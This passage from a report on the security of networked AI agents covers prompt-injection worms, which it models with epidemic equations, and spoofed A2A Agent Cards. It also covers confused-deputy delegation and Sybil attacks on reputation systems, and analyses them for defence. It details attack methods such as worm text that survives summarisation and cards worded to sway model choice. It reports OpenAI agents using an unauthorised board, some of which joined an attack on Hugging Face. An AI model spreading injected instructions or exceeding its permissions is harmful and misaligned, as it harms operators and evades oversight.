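*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of security in automated trading, uses the same product. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) calculates the number of readers by dividing the rate at which a compromised agent contacts others by the rate at which compromised agents recover. For example, an agent that reaches four new readers a day and stays compromised for three days reaches 12. Faster clean-up therefore lowers R even if the model is just as easy to fool.

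Suppose 12 agents read what a compromised agent writes before its operator cleans it, and each has a 10% chance of accepting the text and passing it on. Then R is 12 × 0.10 = 1.2, and the number of victims grows by a fifth with each round. Growth slows as the text increasingly reaches agents that it has already compromised. If agents meet at random and nobody falls victim twice, the final share of victims, z, satisfies an equation from epidemic theory:

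1 − z = e^(−Rz)

The left side is the share of agents that the instruction never reaches. On the right, Rz is the average number of successful transmissions aimed at each agent over the whole outbreak, and e^(−Rz) is the chance that a given agent receives none. For R = 1.2, z is about 0.31, so the outbreak reaches about 31% of agents, or 3,100 in a network of 10,000.

This is the size of an outbreak that takes off. With these numbers, a worm that starts with one agent dies out by chance about two times in three. An attacker who starts with ten agents in different parts of the network has about a 98% chance of setting off an outbreak of this size.

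If better models halve the chance to 5%, R falls to 0.6 and each round is smaller than the one before. The expected total, counting the first agent, is then 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 agents, instead of thousands. An attacker can still do damage below the threshold by compromising many agents directly. If a popular post compromises 100 agents at once, the total would be about 250.

Improvements matter less when R starts far above 1. Zhang, Wei and colleagues assume that a compromised agent meets five peers per cycle, which produces from 2.0 new victims per cycle for Kimi-K2.5 to 4.2 for MiniMax-M2.5. They project that the compromised share of 40,000 agents would settle at 95% to 97% if operators cleaned 5% of the compromised agents each cycle, and at 37% to 58% if they cleaned half. These projections depend on the assumed number of peers and on success rates measured in a quiet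 test channel with up to three attempts per target. With one peer per cycle and half the victims cleaned, the same model predicts that the worm dies out.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured R in a simulation. Its agents were personal assistants that never messaged one another but read and wrote documents that their users exchanged. A compromised assistant put the malicious text into documents it drafted. In the larger tests, with 30 assistants and three malicious documents at the start, each early victim compromised 1.3 to 2.1 others. The attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 90% to 100% of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-OSS-120B. If all three starting assistants were compromised, the random-mixing equation would predict roughly 57% to 85% for those values of R, which is close to the simulated results but too low for the worst cases.

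### Why hubs matter

Random mixing is a poor description of most networks, because a few agents usually have far more contacts than the rest. Let k be the number of links an agent has. In a large network whose links are otherwise random, a worm can take off only if its chance of crossing a link exceeds the threshold

T = mean(k) / (mean(k²) − mean(k))

A worm reaches an agent by following a link, and links lead disproportionately to well-connected agents. An agent with 40 links is ten times as likely to be at the end of a random link as an agent with four. Once compromised, it can pass the malicious instruction along its 39 other links. If k is the number of links an agent has, an agent reached through a random link has on average (mean(k²) − mean(k)) / mean(k) onward links. The worm grows if this number, multiplied by the chance of crossing each link, is above 1.

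Suppose a network has 100 agents, of which 90 have four links and ten have 40. The mean of k is 7.6 and the mean of k² is 174.4, so the threshold T is 7.6 / (174.4 − 7.6), or about 4.6%. If all the agents had 7.6 links, the mean of k² would be 57.76 and the threshold about 15%. A worm with a 10% chance of crossing each link would die out in the even network but could spread widely in the one with hubs, although both have the same number of links. Limiting the ten hubs to ten links each would raise the threshold to about 23%.

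The formula assumes that links run both ways, but a forum account can have many readers and read almost nothing. A worm cannot easily compromise such an account by posting on the forum, but an attacker who takes it over by another route, such as a stolen access key, can reach all its readers. An agent that both reads widely and has many readers is a more natural target for a worm.

The extreme case is a broadcast forum where every agent reads every post, so each agent's number of readers grows with the population. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* calculates that with more than ten agents, R on such a forum would exceed 1 for even the most resistant model it considered. This estimate of R is probably too high, because it assumes that every successfully injected agent also passes the text on.

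#### Experiments on network shape

In the document-sharing simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, hubs formed without anyone designing them. About 53% of compromised assistants infected nobody, while the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of transmissions. The three biggest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their simulation. Documents could also act as hubs, and one kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and caused 22 of the 30 infections in its run.

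The largest experiment on network shape concerns shared conventions. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents in which pairs tried to choose the same word. To make this feasible, they used tables of choice probabilities extracted from four language models instead of running the models live. After a population of 10,000 had settled on one word, they added "committed" agents that always used the other word and measured how many it took to change everyone's choice.

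On the network with the strongest hubs, the median share of committed agents needed was about 3% when they occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they occupied the least connected positions. On a more even network, the shares were about 6%, 13% and 15%. The 4.6% threshold above is a chance of transmission per link, so it can't be compared with these shares. Agents in this experiment also chose a word based on their last five interactions, whereas a single exposure may be enough for a prompt injection. But the advantage of well-connected positions, which held in every condition the team tested, does carry over to prompt injection.

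Two smaller studies suggest something similar. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) tracked unsupported claims and found that R was 0.86 in a ring of agents and 1.21 in a scale-free network, where a few agents have most of the links. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fitted a model to the spread of malicious instructions among agents arranged in a star, a chain, or a fully connected group. The model matched the overall adoption curves, but each group had only five agents and ran for five rounds, too few to show how a large network would behave.

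### How far the epidemic comparison holds

The 31% estimate assumes every agent has the same 10% chance of accepting the text and passing it on. Suppose instead that half the agents run a model with a 20% chance and the other half run an immune model. The average and R are still 10% and 1.2, but the outbreak reaches only about 16% of agents because half can't be infected. If the vulnerable agents also communicate only with each other, R among them is 2.4, and the worm reaches about 88% of them, or 44% of all agents. The same average success rate can therefore produce very different outbreaks, depending on which agents run which model and which agents communicate with each other.

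An agent's chance of accepting a malicious instruction also depends on how the instruction arrives. Wu and colleagues gave agents 20 tasks in three versions: a legitimate request, a direct request to do something forbidden, and a half-finished job in which another agent had apparently begun the forbidden action. In the four model set-ups they tested in the standard format, agents caused harm in 0% to 5% of legitimate tasks and 40% to 95% of half-finished ones. The harm rate was 5 to 45 percentage points higher for half-finished jobs than for direct requests. A model's record of refusing malicious requests may therefore be weak evidence of how it treats malicious work that a peer hands over.

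Susceptibility is not fixed either, because attackers can keep searching. *Share-Borne AI Virus* needed 4,002 development runs to find text that spread reliably among agents on GPT-5.6 Luna. It stopped searching on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of cost, when about a fifth of the attacks were reaching a second agent. GPT-5.6 Luna had looked similarly resistant at a comparable point in the search.

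Text also changes as agents copy it. In AgentWorm's direct route, each agent had to reproduce the instructions, which became vaguer and less authoritative with every hop. The chance of spreading from one agent to the next was 74%, compared with 96% for skills, which agents pass on as unaltered files. A small loss per hop can end an outbreak. If R starts at 1.2 and paraphrasing cuts it by a tenth at each hop, it falls below 1 after two hops.

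Attackers can keep an instruction effective as agents copy or summarise it. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an attacker-controlled server restored the original wording in each new document, so errors didn't build up. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes an automated method for generating text that keeps its effect after a model summarises it. However, a worm that relies on an outside server is easier to stop, because an operator can limit which addresses an agent may connect to.

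A worm's spread on a forum depends partly on how the site ranks posts, a factor with no close equivalent in biological epidemics. Ranking affects how many agents read a malicious post, and the worm can influence the ranking by making each compromised agent vote for the post. If the post has a 10% chance of compromising each reader, R is 0.6 with six readers per victim and 1.2 with 12, so a better position in the feed can raise R above 1 with no change to the text. Reduced visibility can help defenders. Spam on Moltbook buried most posts within minutes, and a site that demotes a suspicious post reduces R for every agent at once.

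Many people who recover from an infection are immune for a while, but a cleaned agent can be reinfected by reading the same post an hour later. In the document-sharing simulations, some chains of infection stalled for more than 20 time steps and then resumed because the documents were still in circulation. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) notes that restoring a safe state also becomes much harder once agents share a memory store. Clean-up therefore has to cover wherever the instruction is still stored, as well as the agents that have read it.

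### Has it happened outside the laboratory?

None of these studies documents a confirmed case of a malicious prompt spreading by itself from agent to agent outside a test environment. Zenity's harmless campaign on Moltbook came close to demonstrating the first stages, and other accounts republished variations of its posts. But nobody showed that the text had taken control of agents and made them republish it.

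Prompt injections that copy themselves have emerged without a human writing them. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a September 2026 OpenAI report that such injections appeared while the company was training its models against attacks, and that they copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages. OpenAI observed no effect outside simulated tools. Researchers have also demonstrated worms on other kinds of agent. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration in which malicious text spread between AI coding assistants through shared code repositories.

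The closest case on real systems had no outside attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately began exchanging messages on an unauthorised board during an evaluation. According to the independent investigation that Wu and colleagues summarise, about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wu and colleagues suggest that an unsafe strategy may spread this way after one agent invents it. They acknowledge that the incident doesn't prove this, since the agents might have found the board independently or received common inputs that led them to it.

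News reports also use "AI worm" to mean a program that uses a language model to break into computers. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a working example, which the researchers ran only inside a contained virtual network. That worm exploits flaws in ordinary software, so it could attack a machine with no agent on it, and training agents to ignore strangers' instructions would not stop it.

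The lack of a confirmed case is only modestly reassuring, because the proof that agents had accepted a worm would be on their operators' machines, where researchers cannot see it.

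## How can an agent know whom it is dealing with and what they may authorise?

An agent that receives a request needs to know who sent it, whether its content is true, and whether the sender may ask for it. Authentication is checking who sent the request, and authorisation is checking whether the sender may make it. An authenticated agent can still pass on malicious text, as in the AgentWorm tests.

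Suppose a warehouse agent sends its company's finance agent a signed message. It says that a supplier has changed banks and asks for £8,000 to go to the new account. The signature is valid, so the message came from the warehouse agent, but that agent may be repeating a forged email. Only the purchasing manager can approve new bank details, so the finance agent should refuse the request even if the supplier has changed banks.

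Authentication also can't establish who is using a key, only that the key is valid. A post made with one of Moltbook's exposed keys would have passed the site's identity check.

### How agents find one another

In A2A, an agent with a task to hand out, called the client, finds another agent in five steps:

1. The client gets the address of an Agent Card. It can try a standard address on a company's web domain, query a registry, or use an address that its operator has configured.
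2. It downloads the card, which has up to 14 fields. The name, the description and the list of abilities are free text.
3. The client's software puts this text into the model's context, and the model picks an agent.
4. The client logs in by a method listed on the card and sends the task.
5. The chosen agent does the work out of the client's sight and returns a result.

*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) places the trust boundary where the text of an agent's card enters the context of the model reading it. An attack can therefore succeed before the advertised agent does anything.

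The simplest failure is a false agent card, which anyone with a web domain can publish. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) notes that publishers describe their own agents' abilities and that nothing in the protocol verifies these descriptions. A dishonest agent can follow every rule of A2A while advertising a skill it lacks, keeping the confidential data it receives, and returning invented results.

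An impostor can also choose a name close to a trusted one, or imitate the trusted name with lookalike characters from another alphabet. Researchers call the deceptive registration or misrepresentation of a tool "tool squatting". *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting* (2025) proposes a managed registry, which keeps strangers from adding entries, but the paper lists a malicious administrator among the possible attackers.

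Someone who tampers with a registry can replace a genuine card. The substituted card can send the client to another host or drop a login requirement, according to *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for AG2, a toolkit for building agents.

The last failure is a silent downgrade to an older version of the protocol. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a server treats a request with no version number as version 0.3. The specification also warns client developers that automatic fallback to older versions can silently remove features. An agent's card lists the versions it supports, so someone who altered the card could list only the old one. The downgrade could also remove protections, since the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* credits version 1.0 with modernised security flows. This risk is still theoretical, and it is not among the 11 weaknesses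 Lotfi and colleagues found in A2A.

### What a signature on a card proves

Under version 1.0, A2A's first stable specification, publishers "MAY" sign their cards, and clients "SHOULD" verify at least one signature before trusting a card. In internet standards, "SHOULD" is a strong recommendation that developers can set aside for good reason. AG2's toolkit has separate features for signing and verifying, and a developer has to turn on each one.

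The publisher signs a card by converting its text to a standard form and computing a signature with a private key. The client checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if the card has changed since it was signed.

Checking a card's signature protects the client only if the public key comes from a trustworthy source. A signature may include a link to the key, so an impostor can sign a false card with their own key, link to that key, and pass the check. To detect this, the client needs a list of keys it already associates with particular companies, which the specification allows but does not require. Even with the right key, the signature shows only who published the card, not whether the agent can do what the card claims.

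### Tests of false cards

In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) tested how a card's wording affects which agent a model chooses. They generated 106 requests to book plane tickets and asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose from a list of cards. The list included the genuine ticketing agent's card and a copy that led to a different address. The researchers varied one feature of the cards at a time.

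| Difference between the two cards | What the models chose |
|---|---|
| One name was three times as long | The shorter name, 96.7% of the time |
| One description repeated the same text three times | The longer description, 89.6% |
| One description was positive, the other negative | The positive description, about 98% |
| Both descriptions had a similar tone | The slightly more positive one, 84% |

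Pasting the same description three times adds no information, so a careful chooser would have had no preference between the cards. The team calls this card spoofing because the added card imitated the genuine one. But the results measure which wording the models preferred, not whether they could tell an impostor from the original. Both models are also old, and newer ones may choose differently.

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested six attacks on A2A's official sample systems for travel, healthcare and finance, and several succeeded every time. Two of the six use Agent Cards. The attacker either publishes a false card in a public registry (card spoofing) or hides malicious functions behind an ordinary-looking card (capability cloaking). Sample systems exist to show developers how a protocol works, so these results are weak evidence about well-defended deployments. *Security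 Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) repeats a figure of up to 70% for spoofing when agents discover one another directly, but that figure comes from other work and is not a rate for A2A.

False cards seem to be rare so far. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million web domains and found only 310 valid cards. Two people read them all and judged 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent and included an instruction for other agents to recommend it first. The reviewers judged only the text, so a card with plausible lies would have counted as harmless. The search also missed private registries.

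The team then tested whether a separate language model, with no tools or memory, could screen cards before the client's own model read them. They made ten manipulated versions of each of 60 harmless cards. The best screening model caught 97.0% of the manipulated cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. On another 260 cards, written entirely by a model, nine screening models caught between 25.8% and 92.3%.

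Screening was harder on the cards found in the wild. GPT-5.5, whose verdicts agreed best with the reviewers', caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards but also flagged 14 harmless ones, so more than a third of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged nearly half of the harmless cards (129). Screening is useful for deciding which cards a person should read, but an operator who blocked every flagged card would shut out many legitimate agents.

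### The confused deputy

An agent can know exactly who sent a request and still not know whether to carry it out. The programmer Norm Hardy gave the standard account of this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His example was a compiler, a program that translates code, on a computer that many customers shared. To record usage statistics, the compiler could write to a system directory, which also held the customers' billing records.

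Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one customer gave the name of the billing file. He had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the compiler overwrote the bills.

The compiler had authority from both its owner and the customer, but no way to specify which authority it was using for which file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and could do so only for files they had permission to use.

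Lotfi and colleagues found a similar weakness in A2A. A server can store a conversation under an identifier, and any logged-in client that has the identifier can start a new task in that conversation. The server then answers using its own access to another client's history. Login establishes the client's identity, but the specification requires permission checks only for tasks, not for conversations. The attacker must first learn the identifier, and a developer can add the missing check.

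### A chain of three agents

Suppose a company has three agents. The reception agent deals with visitors and may not spend money. The operations agent runs the office and may order payments of up to £2,000. Only the payments agent can use the bank account. A stranger's email convinces the reception agent that a £900 catering deposit is due today.

| Request | What the receiving agent checks | Outcome |
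|---|---|---|
| Reception asks operations to get the deposit paid | The message is from reception, and catering is an office matter | Operations agrees |
| Operations asks payments to send £900 | The message is from operations, and £900 is below its limit | Payments sends the money |

The reception agent obtained a payment it had no right to order, even though every identity check was correct. The operations agent was the confused deputy. The payments agent could not detect the problem because the request it received named only the operations agent.

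If the request had listed everyone in the chain, the payments agent could have applied a strict rule and allowed only what every requester may do:

spending limit = min(£0, £2,000) = £0

This rule stops the fraud but also blocks honest requests, because receptionists often need someone else to buy things. Similarly, Hardy's compiler had to record usage for customers who could not write to the statistics file themselves. A more practical rule is that the operations agent treats reception's message as a claim to check. If the company's own records show a £900 deposit due to that account, the operations agent can order the payment on its own authority.

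A2A makes both rules hard to apply across companies, because each agent learns only the identity of its immediate caller. Lotfi and colleagues show that when an agent far down a chain needs a login for an outside service, its request can pass back up the chain and reach the user as if it came from the agent she hired. She cannot see who will use the login, and a dishonest agent along the way could keep a copy and reuse it.

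The A2A specification recommends sending credentials directly to the agent that needs them or, if they travel through a chain of agents, making them usable only by the agent that asked. Lotfi and colleagues object that the protocol never identifies that agent, so nobody can enforce this restriction. Their findings come from a formal model of the specification, not from attacks on running systems. About 73% of the weaknesses their software proposed survived expert review. They have reported the two most severe, including this one, to A2A's maintainers.

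### Proposals for agent identity

| Proposal | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed card | The holder of a certain key published this card, and nobody has changed it since | Whether its claims are true |
| Verifiable credential | A third party vouches for a fact about the agent or its operator | Whether the third party checked properly, and how the agent will behave |
| Delegation token | Someone gave this agent permission for a limited task | Whether the agent is using the permission as that person intended |

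A verifiable credential is a signed statement from an issuer, such as a regulator or an auditor, that an agent can show to others. Lotfi and colleagues propose something similar for abilities, where an independent party would sign a particular skill on a card and clients would check that signature before sending sensitive work.

A delegation token is a digital permit that an agent presents with its request. In the catering example, a manager could give the operations agent a token to spend up to £900 with one caterer before 6 p.m. The operations agent would exchange it for a narrower token that lets the payments agent send £900 to that caterer's account once. The reception agent has no spending token, so it cannot pass on permission to spend.

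Lotfi and colleagues suggest building this on OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a web standard for swapping one token for another. The new token would record who began the chain and which agents have handled the request. It would work only for the intended recipient and only with the sender's key, so a stolen copy would be useless. Such tokens limit the damage from prompt injection but don't prevent it, so a stranger could still trick the operations agent into spending its £900 on food that nobody wants.

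*Agents run amok* (Kirk, 2026), a post for the identity software company Okta, argues that agents should use short-lived tokens that an intermediary grants on behalf of a real user, with a record of every grant and action. This would help investigators after a fraud. But an agent may contact dozens of services a day, and if each request carried its operator's name, the services could combine their records into a detailed account of her health, money and interests. Central records of who owns which agent can also leak, as Moltbook's did.

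A permanent identifier causes much the same problem even without a name. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft internet standard, warns that an agent that presents an identical card everywhere can be tracked across settings. Under the draft, the issuer would sign scrambled versions of all the card's entries, and the agent would unscramble only those that a particular service needs to see. Two services could still match the issuer's signature unless the agent used a fresh copy of the card with each. This version of the draft expired on 1 September 2026.

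The payments agent doesn't need the manager's name, only confirmation that someone with the right authority approved the £900. An issuer could keep the name private and disclose it only in a fraud investigation. This would hide the name from the services her agents deal with, but the issuer would still hold it and its records could leak. Credentials that nobody can link also make it harder for others to notice when one operator is behind many agents.

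## Can reputation and agreement among agents be trusted?

A credential can establish who runs an agent, but not whether the agent does good work. To help others judge that, a reputation system collects reports of past dealings, combines them into a score, and shows the score to anyone deciding which agents to read or hire. The score should predict how an agent will behave. It also gives operators a reason to behave well, since a bad record loses them business. Both functions depend on reports being honest and on operators being unable to escape their bad records.

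### How to cheat a score

Suppose 20 honest accounts have rated an agent 2 out of 5. Its operator opens 40 false accounts, and each of them rates the agent 5. The mean rises to

(20 × 2 + 40 × 5) / 60 = 4

More generally, if n honest ratings have a mean of m and the highest rating allowed is M, the number of false top ratings needed to raise the mean to a target s is

k = n(s − m) / (M − s)

The number of false accounts the operator needs therefore grows only in proportion to the number of honest ratings. With 200 honest ratings, the operator would need 400 false accounts, which is little obstacle if accounts are free. Replacing the mean with the median doesn't help. Although the median resists a few extreme values, 21 false accounts would outnumber the 20 honest ones and move it from 2 to 5.

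The same accounts can make false complaints. If 20 honest accounts have rated a competitor 5, 20 false ratings of 1 lower its mean to 3. Operators of real agents can also cheat by agreeing to exchange top ratings. In a group of ten agents, each would get nine top ratings this way.

An operator whose agent has earned a bad record can register it again under a new name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). If new names are free, a returning cheat looks exactly like an honest newcomer, so a community has to distrust all newcomers until they have proved themselves, which disadvantages the honest ones. Friedman and Resnick showed that no other arrangement does much better while names stay free. The alternatives are to charge for entry or to have an intermediary issue each person a single, irreplaceable name.

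Finally, an operator can build a good record to exploit it later. Suppose an agent completes 50 jobs worth £10 each, earns a rating of 5 for every one, then takes a £5,000 advance and never does the work. The victim rates it 1, but its mean rating is still 4.9. All 51 ratings are honest, so a system that only looks for false ones would find nothing wrong.

### Why false accounts are hard to exclude

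In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur named the attack and showed why it is so hard to prevent. He distinguished an entity, such as a person or a computer, from the identities it presents to others. Without a trusted authority to link identities to entities, two identities can directly prove that they belong to different entities only by doing something that one entity could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time it takes to solve one.

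An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass such tests as 50 participants. The tests must also take place simultaneously, because an attacker who can take them one after another can obtain any number of identities. Moltbook's reverse CAPTCHA has this weakness because a program can pass it for one account after another. The test may slow the creation of a large fleet of accounts, but it doesn't limit the fleet's size.

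Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't stop an attacker from creating many identities. If a newcomer needs five vouchers, an attacker who already has five accounts can admit as many more as they like. If members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with the resources for only one account can present a different name to each group of five. In a network of 100 honest members, that gives the attacker 20 identities.

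Douceur concluded that a large network needs some central authority to certify identities, though this reliance may be implicit. For example, when Moltbook asks an agent's owner to post a code on X, it depends on X to limit how many accounts one person can have. Douceur warned that such a system can lose its protection when the outside authority changes its rules for unrelated reasons.

### EigenTrust and the value of a trusted starting point

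A network that can't exclude false accounts may still give them little influence. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed a way to do this for file-sharing networks, where malicious users were offering fake files. The algorithm weights each account's opinion in proportion to that account's reputation, and it relies on a few accounts that the network's designers trust from the start.

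Each account first subtracts its unsatisfactory dealings with every other account from its satisfactory ones. It sets negative results to zero and divides the rest by their total, so that its trust in others adds up to 1. The algorithm then repeats this update until the weights stop changing:

new tᵢ = (1 − a) × Σⱼ cⱼᵢtⱼ + a × pᵢ

Here tᵢ is the weight of account i, and cⱼᵢ is the share of account j's trust that goes to account i. The sum adds up the trust account i receives, scaling each contribution by the weight of the account giving it. The last term returns a fixed fraction a of all weight to the pre-trusted accounts in every round. If there are ten of them, pᵢ is 0.1 for each and zero for every other account.

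Suppose an attacker creates 2,000 fake accounts that praise one another, and no outside account trusts any of them. Only the pre-trusted accounts start with weight, and in each round a fake account can gain weight only from accounts that trust it. Those are all fake accounts with no weight to give, so the whole group stays at zero however many accounts the attacker adds.

A single mistaken endorsement lets false accounts gain weight. For example, a small network might have a pre-trusted auditor, an honest agent and a group of false accounts, with a = 0.2. At first, the auditor and the honest agent trust only each other. Then someone deceives the honest agent into giving 10% of its trust to one of the false accounts.

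| | Auditor | Honest agent | All false accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mistake | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| After the mistake | 47% | 38% | 15% |

The endorsement passes only about 3% of the network's weight to the group in each round. But the false accounts trust nobody outside the group, so they keep 80% of the weight they already hold, and their share builds up to 15%. That share would be the same with two false accounts or 2,000. In a larger network the honest agent would have less weight to pass on, but an attacker could also deceive more than one agent. This is a particular concern with language models, since a prompt injection may be enough to obtain an endorsement.

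Kamvar and colleagues report that in their simulations EigenTrust greatly reduced bad downloads even when up to 70% of accounts were colluding. They warn that pre-trusted accounts must not belong to the attackers, and suggest choosing very few, such as those of the network's designers.

EigenTrust handles the other attacks unevenly. A complaint can remove only the complainer's own trust, so a stranger's false complaint does no harm. A bad record counts the same as no record, so a cheat gains nothing by changing names, but the algorithm also can't show that an agent is worse than a newcomer. It offers little protection against betrayal, because 50 good dealings and one disastrous one leave a balance of 49.

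### What a symmetric score cannot do

In 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that symmetric reputation systems, a large class, can't fully resist Sybil attacks. Traupman describes a system as symmetric if its scores stay the same when the accounts are relabelled. In such a system, for example one that takes a simple mean of all ratings, an account's score depends only on the pattern of ratings around it, and no account has a special role because of who owns it.

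The theorem assumes that an attacker can create any number of accounts and any ratings among them, and that the system ranks at least some accounts above others. An operator with a low-ranked agent can then use false accounts to copy the entire network, including every rating. The system can't use names to tell the two identical patterns of ratings apart, so it must give the operator's copy of the top account the same score as the real one.

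This theorem proves that a successful attack always exists, but doesn't establish how much effort it takes. Copying a network of a million accounts, for example, takes a million false ones. Still, no formula applied equally to everyone can make Sybil attacks impossible.

The theorem doesn't apply to asymmetric systems because they measure reputation from a particular starting point. EigenTrust's pre-trusted accounts make it asymmetric, but the example above shows that asymmetry alone doesn't make a system Sybil-proof. A single false account that trusted nobody would have received about 3% of the weight, so creating a group multiplied the attacker's share more than fourfold. Cheng and Friedman did prove that certain asymmetric systems are Sybil-proof, according to *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021).

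One asymmetric approach scores accounts by maximum flow. It treats each rating as a pipe whose width is the amount of trust, and an account's score is the most trust that could flow to it from the account requesting the score. Ratings between false accounts don't widen the pipes leading into their group, so none of them can score higher than the attacker could have scored with one account. However, many of them may reach that same score, so counting their votes separately removes the protection. Scores also depend on which account requests them, so there is no single public score.

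### Reputation among agents today

Moltbook's karma depends on votes, and accounts were so easy to create that Wiz counted 88 for every owner. The closest thing to a public test of manipulating karma is Zenity Labs' campaign, in which the researchers upvoted their own posts. In *Lessons from Moltbook*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tran (2026) describes how an operator could use many agents to make a view look like a consensus among independent parties. She also points to posts with injected text that makes agents upvote. Those votes would come from real agents with different owners, so a search for false accounts would miss them.

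A more ambitious system is ERC-8004, a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) presents it as an addition to A2A that lets agents find and assess agents they don't already know. It has been live since January 2026, with one registry that gives each agent an identity and another that records feedback. The standard also defines a third registry, for independent checks of an agent's work, but nobody had deployed that registry on the main blockchains by mid-May.

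In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found about 173,000 registered agents, but most were placeholders. Only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. To look for Sybil attacks, they traced each reviewer's account to whoever first funded it and flagged reviewers who shared a funder.

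| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A shared funder suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, since a platform may fund the accounts of many unrelated users. Among agents that also had other feedback, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues think the pattern looks more like automated rating than independent reviews. That would make the scores uninformative even if nobody meant to deceive.

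The registry forbids an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can rate it from a new account. Reviewers also don't have to prove that they have dealt with the agent. At least 98.7% of the records on each blockchain included neither evidence of payment nor a link to a task.

Scores are easy to move because the registry's built-in summary is a plain mean and ratings have almost no upper or lower limit. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records with a mean of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that mean to zero. With ratings capped at 100, the formula for k applies, and the median agent on each blockchain would need just one false top rating to reach a mean of 90, because most agents have so few ratings. On Base that rating costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent there had received $0.70 in traceable payments. Such sums are too small to attract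 much fraud, and the study did not establish that anyone had lost money because of a false score. But the price of a rating would stay the same if agents began to handle thousands of dollars.

The standard's designers never recommended trusting the plain mean. Anyone who requests a summary must name the reviewers to include. This makes the score asymmetric, which could offer a way around Cheng and Friedman's theorem, but it is hard to know which reviewers to name. The designers expected services that rate reviewers to emerge, but Xiong and colleagues found that this had not yet happened.

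An earlier draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required an agent to authorise each reviewer in advance. Authorisation would have stopped strangers from making false complaints, but an agent could have withheld it from a customer it expected to disappoint. The draft stated that Sybil attacks would still be possible.

Newer proposals make trust depend more on who is asking. Ethereum's *ERC-8107* would let each agent record whom it endorses and whom it refuses to deal with, and an agent's own refusals would override other agents' endorsements when it makes decisions. *AgentValve* (2026) would limit the influence of a group of false accounts to the amount of trust that honest agents extend to the group, so adding accounts wouldn't increase the group's influence. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would carry over an agent's penalty when it drops one registration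 and takes another, but this can't catch an operator who starts again with an entirely separate identity.

### Many voices, one source

Agents also rely on reputation informally whenever they believe something because several others agree on it. Agreement is good evidence only if the others reached their conclusions separately. If three agents give the same address for a supplier because they all read the same post, they provide one piece of evidence, rather than the three they would provide if each had checked the address itself.

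Misleading agreement can arise without any false accounts or bad intentions. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how in their 1992 theory of informational cascades. Suppose agents decide one after another whether a skill is safe. Each runs its own test, which is right 70% of the time, and sees earlier agents' decisions but not their test results. If the first two call the skill safe, the third should agree even if its own test indicates otherwise, because two results outweigh one. The fourth agent is in the same position, as is every agent after it, so a thousand agents may agree on the basis of only two tests.

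If an agent follows its own test whenever the evidence is evenly balanced, a cascade settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time, however many agents join. If 101 agents decided without seeing one another's answers, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. An attacker can start a cascade towards the wrong answer by supplying only the first two opinions.

### An experiment on agreement and correction

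In *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) tested how agents respond to apparent agreement and whether corrections undo the damage. His simulated network had twelve agents, three each of researchers, verifiers, publishers and coordinators. All ran Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and prepared short briefs about fictional events or resources such as meal kits. A separate agent wrote misleading reports. The software kept its own record of the facts and of who had permission to do what, so Boots could compare agents' claims with the evidence they had seen. The study had 1,080 research units, each a single trial or one branch of a simulated network.

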